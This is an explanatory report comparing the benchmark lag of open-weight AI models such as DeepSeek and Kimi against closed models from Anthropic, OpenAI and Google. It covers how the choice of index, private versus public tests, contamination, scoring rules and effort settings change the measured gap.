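Changing only the scale, with the same model, alters the measured lag even more. Epoch AI's 2025 table gives V3 a score of 132.3 and Claude 3 Opus only 126.8. No closed model passed V3's score until 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. By the look-back rule, V3 was 105 days, or 3.4 months, behind on this scale.

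| Open-weight model | Scale | First closed model at its level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Epoch's index, 2025 table | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Progress Index | a model from September 2024 | 4.3 months |

The choice of scale changes V3's lag by 6.4 months, more than the difference between V3 on one scale and R1 on another. That choice probably explains most of the 9.8-month peak. R1 still matters for the votes because it brought open-weight models within 5 points of o1 in the style-controlled ratings that Stanford later published.

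The 9.8-month lag is especially uncertain. Version 4.1 consists of tests that were hard for the best models of 2026, so models from 2024 score few points, and the order of the oldest models is noisy, according to the page. On its scores, the small model Solar Mini would have led all open models in early 2024, ahead of the clearly stronger Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-2-70B, so the page omits it. Artificial Analysis has also labelled some index scores, mostly for older models, as estimates pending its own tests, and its method for estimating them is unclear. If Claude 3 Opus's score were slightly too high, V3 would instead match a later model. If that model were GPT-4o, for example, the lag would fall to about 7.5 months.

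SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* avoids the problem by comparing models on tests from their own time. It sets the best result in each period to 100. On that scale GPT-4o scored 95.5, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven months after GPT-4o's first release, scored 94.1.

By the more credible scores, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to four months that winter. Arena's voters saw almost no difference, which is compatible with such a lag if the leading models of both kinds could handle most of their requests.

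### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin plotted open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line fitted to the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust the result and repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the coding index, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other measures the lag had grown moderately.

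The straight line was also sensitive to the doubtful early scores. On version 4.1, the lag fell from 9.8 months at DeepSeek-V3 to 3.4 months at GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On Epoch's scale, V3's lag was already 3.4 months, and a line starting from that figure would show no decline to extrapolate. Mixing two scales can't establish a trend, but it shows how much of the apparent decline depends on a few old scores.

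On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index was about three months, which is closer to the flat average of just under five months than to zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the Progress Index didn't exist in June and Dborin's average gives every measure equal weight. The prediction of zero still failed, because no downloadable model had caught up with the closed leader.

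## Why the gap depends on the test

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and 12 points behind on version 5, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October 2026, although neither model had changed. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the new version, up from 40% in September. More of the tests also involve long agentic tasks.

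Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed several models' scores on version 4.3. The table sets them beside the scores on version 5.

| Model | Access | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights promised for 4 November | 55 | 46 | −9 |

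Kimi had been 2 points ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On version 5 it was 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra but only 4 behind Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, so the new tests separated those two companies from everyone else as much as they separated closed models from open ones.

The 12-point gap counts Kimi as open-weight, although on 27 October Moonshot had only promised to release its weights. The best models people could download that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot posted Kimi's weights eight days later, which made the 26-point figure out of date.

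Closed developers have since moved further ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 5 with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59. If Kimi is still at 46, the gap is 19 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December, but that matches only the gap to the models that led in late October.

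### Privacy or difficulty

In version 5, Artificial Analysis made more of its tests private and also made them harder, so Kimi's lower score can't be traced to one change or the other. It removed three tests, added two and revised three others. A model trained on public questions would lose that advantage on private ones, but a model that was weaker at long tasks would also lose points, even if its developer had never seen a test question.

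The results for individual tests are more informative. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that the model carries out by typing commands. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from open-source projects, and a solution counts if the project's maintainer would accept it. The table gives the scores at version 5's launch.

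| Test | Weight in the index | Private | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2 (hard physics questions) | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | 18 |
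| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Kimi leads |

Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels FrontierCode 2.0 as a private dataset but doesn't give Terminal-Bench-Science that label. The index's weights show whether the other tests are private. FrontierCode, CritPt, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience all have private questions and together make up 55% of the index. That leaves only 5% of the private share, too little to include either HLE-Diamond or Terminal-Bench 4.0.

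The two widest gaps are therefore on tests that Artificial Analysis doesn't count as private. Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt, and Kimi scored 25.5% on FrontierCode (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Multiplying the difference between these two models on each test by the test's weight shows how much each test adds to the 12-point gap: 3.1 points for HLE-Diamond, 3.8 for Terminal-Bench-Science, 3.1 for FrontierCode and 1.6 for CritPt.

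These four tests, all new or revised, account for about 11.5 points, nearly the whole gap. On the other half of the index, the two models score about the same overall. The two public tests contribute 6.9 points and the two private ones 4.7, so difficulty and type of task probably widened the gap more than privacy did. HLE-Diamond is stronger evidence for this than Terminal-Bench-Science, because it comes from an older public test, while developers have had little time to train on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public but new.

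Part of the widening may come from how the tests score work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check, and on FrontierCode a single serious failure results in a score of zero. If each task had ten independent checks, a model that passed each check 95% of the time would complete 60% of tasks, while one that passed each check 90% of the time would complete only 35%. Real checks aren't independent, but the example shows how a small difference in reliability can become a gap about as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi.

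Removing easy questions also widens a gap. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of CritPt v2's 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. If GPT-6 Astra and Kimi could both solve those 30, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points instead of 27. A saturated test such as MMLU narrows the gap.

The gap also varies among tests of the same skill, such as coding. Dborin found that open models were only a month or two behind on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and Kimi led Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on FrontierCode Kimi scored little more than half as high as Opus 5.5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, reported a Terminal-Bench score of 65.7%, slightly below the 67.2% that Artificial Analysis measured, so Kimi's lead there doesn't depend on a flattering score from Moonshot. But developers also choose which test results to publish, and Willison noted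 that Moonshot's selection showed Kimi about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Eight private tests and nine public ones

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, makes the most direct comparison of private and public tests. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

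The study sets thresholds along each test's scale, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. It dates each gap to the release of the open model that closed it. If the same two models appear at several thresholds of one test, the study counts them once. This left about 110 crossings across 17 tests.

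These figures tend to be longer than lags from the look-back rule, because one strong open model can close several old gaps at once. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule from examples. A reader of the study quoted CAISI's result as 46%, which closed models had first reached in November 2025, so V4 Pro was five months behind by the look-back rule. But it would also have been the first open model to cross lower thresholds that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had crossed eight or nine months earlier, and the study's method would count those gaps too.

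The study doesn't include CAISI's score of 46% for V4 Pro because CAISI ran the test differently from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose scores the study uses. According to the same reader, GPT-5.5 scored 79% in CAISI's evaluation and 85% in the foundation's. The gap between the two models is 33 points on CAISI's scores, but would be 39 if V4 Pro's 46% were compared with the foundation's 85%. One of the study's authors had expected V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it did, and said that scores like CAISI's could change the results.

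Missing scores are a problem throughout, because if nobody has tested an important model, the first recorded crossing may not be the real one. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge each threshold and reject those where a missing model would probably have changed the gap a lot. They overruled some of its decisions, each time restoring a crossing it had rejected. These judgments are reasonable, but different ones would give somewhat different lags.

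The method is also sensitive to luck. The first model to cross a threshold is likely to have scored a little higher than it usually would. A test that includes more closed models gives closed developers more chances at a lucky early crossing, which would make the gap look too long.

### Training on the test

The usual explanation for the difference between private and public tests is that open models have learned from the public questions. This can happen by accident, when a developer fails to remove the questions from its training data, or because the developer adjusts the model until it does well on a particular test. The researchers suspect that both happen. They also speculate that the gap is even larger on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers and more varied data to learn from.

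In April 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a milder view. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading closed American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. If so, a closed model will often be better than an open one with the same score on a popular test. But Lambert also calls the Chinese models strong and thinks it would be naive to credit their success to overfitting alone. Lambert finds open models very far behind on two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but both are among the study's eight private tests, so this is not separate evidence.

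The twofold difference probably overstates the effect of training on public tests, partly because some of the "private" tests have leaked, and the leaks mostly favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. For ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, testers send questions to closed developers' own servers, but they usually run open models through other companies, so the open developers don't receive the questions. If closed models gained from this exposure, they reached the score thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the gap on private tests look too long.

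Developers reported some of the scores on public tests, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, all of the open-weight crossings come from five open models that the study added by hand from public or self-reported sources. Developers tend to test their models under favourable conditions, which would make the gap on public tests look too short.

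The public and private tests also measure different things. Open models are furthest behind on the three tests that the study classes as reasoning, all of which are private. The long lags on these tests could arise because the questions are private or because of the type of problem, much as in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. A cleaner comparison would use only the six tests that one independent evaluator ran the same way for every model. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons), though these two sets also cover different skills.

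Saturation is a less likely explanation for the shorter lag on public tests. It narrows the gap in points, but it also leaves few thresholds for models to cross. The old, saturated tests therefore add few recent crossings to the study, so the 4–6 month lag for 2026 must come mostly from public tests that were still difficult.

A better way to detect training on test questions is to compare two sets that are equally hard. Artificial Analysis has published part of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and adjusted that part so that models score similarly on the public and private questions. If a later model does clearly better on the public questions, training on them would be the natural explanation.

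### Hosting and effort

Anyone can host an open-weight model. The people who run WeirdML, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath send their questions to outside hosts that promise not to keep them, so that Chinese developers don't see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* warns that errors in a host's setup can make a model slightly worse in ways that are hard to notice. Such errors would lengthen the measured lag on private tests in particular, but the study doesn't estimate by how much.

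Outside hosting is unlikely to explain Kimi's 12-point gap on version 5. Artificial Analysis published that score before Moonshot released the weights, so it almost certainly tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service.

The effort setting affects scores on version 5 much more than hosting seems to. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, 11 points behind Kimi, and 58 at maximum effort, 12 points ahead. Maximum effort cost about ten times as much, $10.04 per task against $0.98. The difference between low and maximum effort also grew between versions 4.3 and 5, from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis compares models at their highest-scoring settings, so this change may explain some of the gap's increase from 3 points to 12.

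However, closed models don't lead only because people spend more on running them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort, 9 points above Kimi, and cost $1.27 per task. Kimi cost $2.11 per task on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That version contains different tasks, so the costs aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that Kimi fell behind for lack of spending.

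### Benchmark eras and single fields

Most benchmarks separate models for only a few years, between the time when nearly every model fails and the time when the leading models all do well. SemiAnalysis therefore compares models on tests from their own era. A lag measured on one test mostly describes the period when that test was hard but not impossible. Terminal-Bench-Science is still at an early stage for open models, most of which scored below 10%.

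SemiAnalysis also argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. This is compatible with the LessWrong study's finding that the gap was smallest at R1 and then grew, because the study measured distance from closed models, while SemiAnalysis is assessing usefulness. R1 came close to the best closed models on the tests of early 2025, when closed models could do much less. Later open models can be further behind and still far more useful, because they have passed the level that many jobs require.

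Open models seem to lag further in cybersecurity than they do on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months in October 2026, compared with Epoch's four-month average across all fields for early 2026. The two estimates use different tests and cover different periods, so the field may not account for the whole difference. Also in October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.
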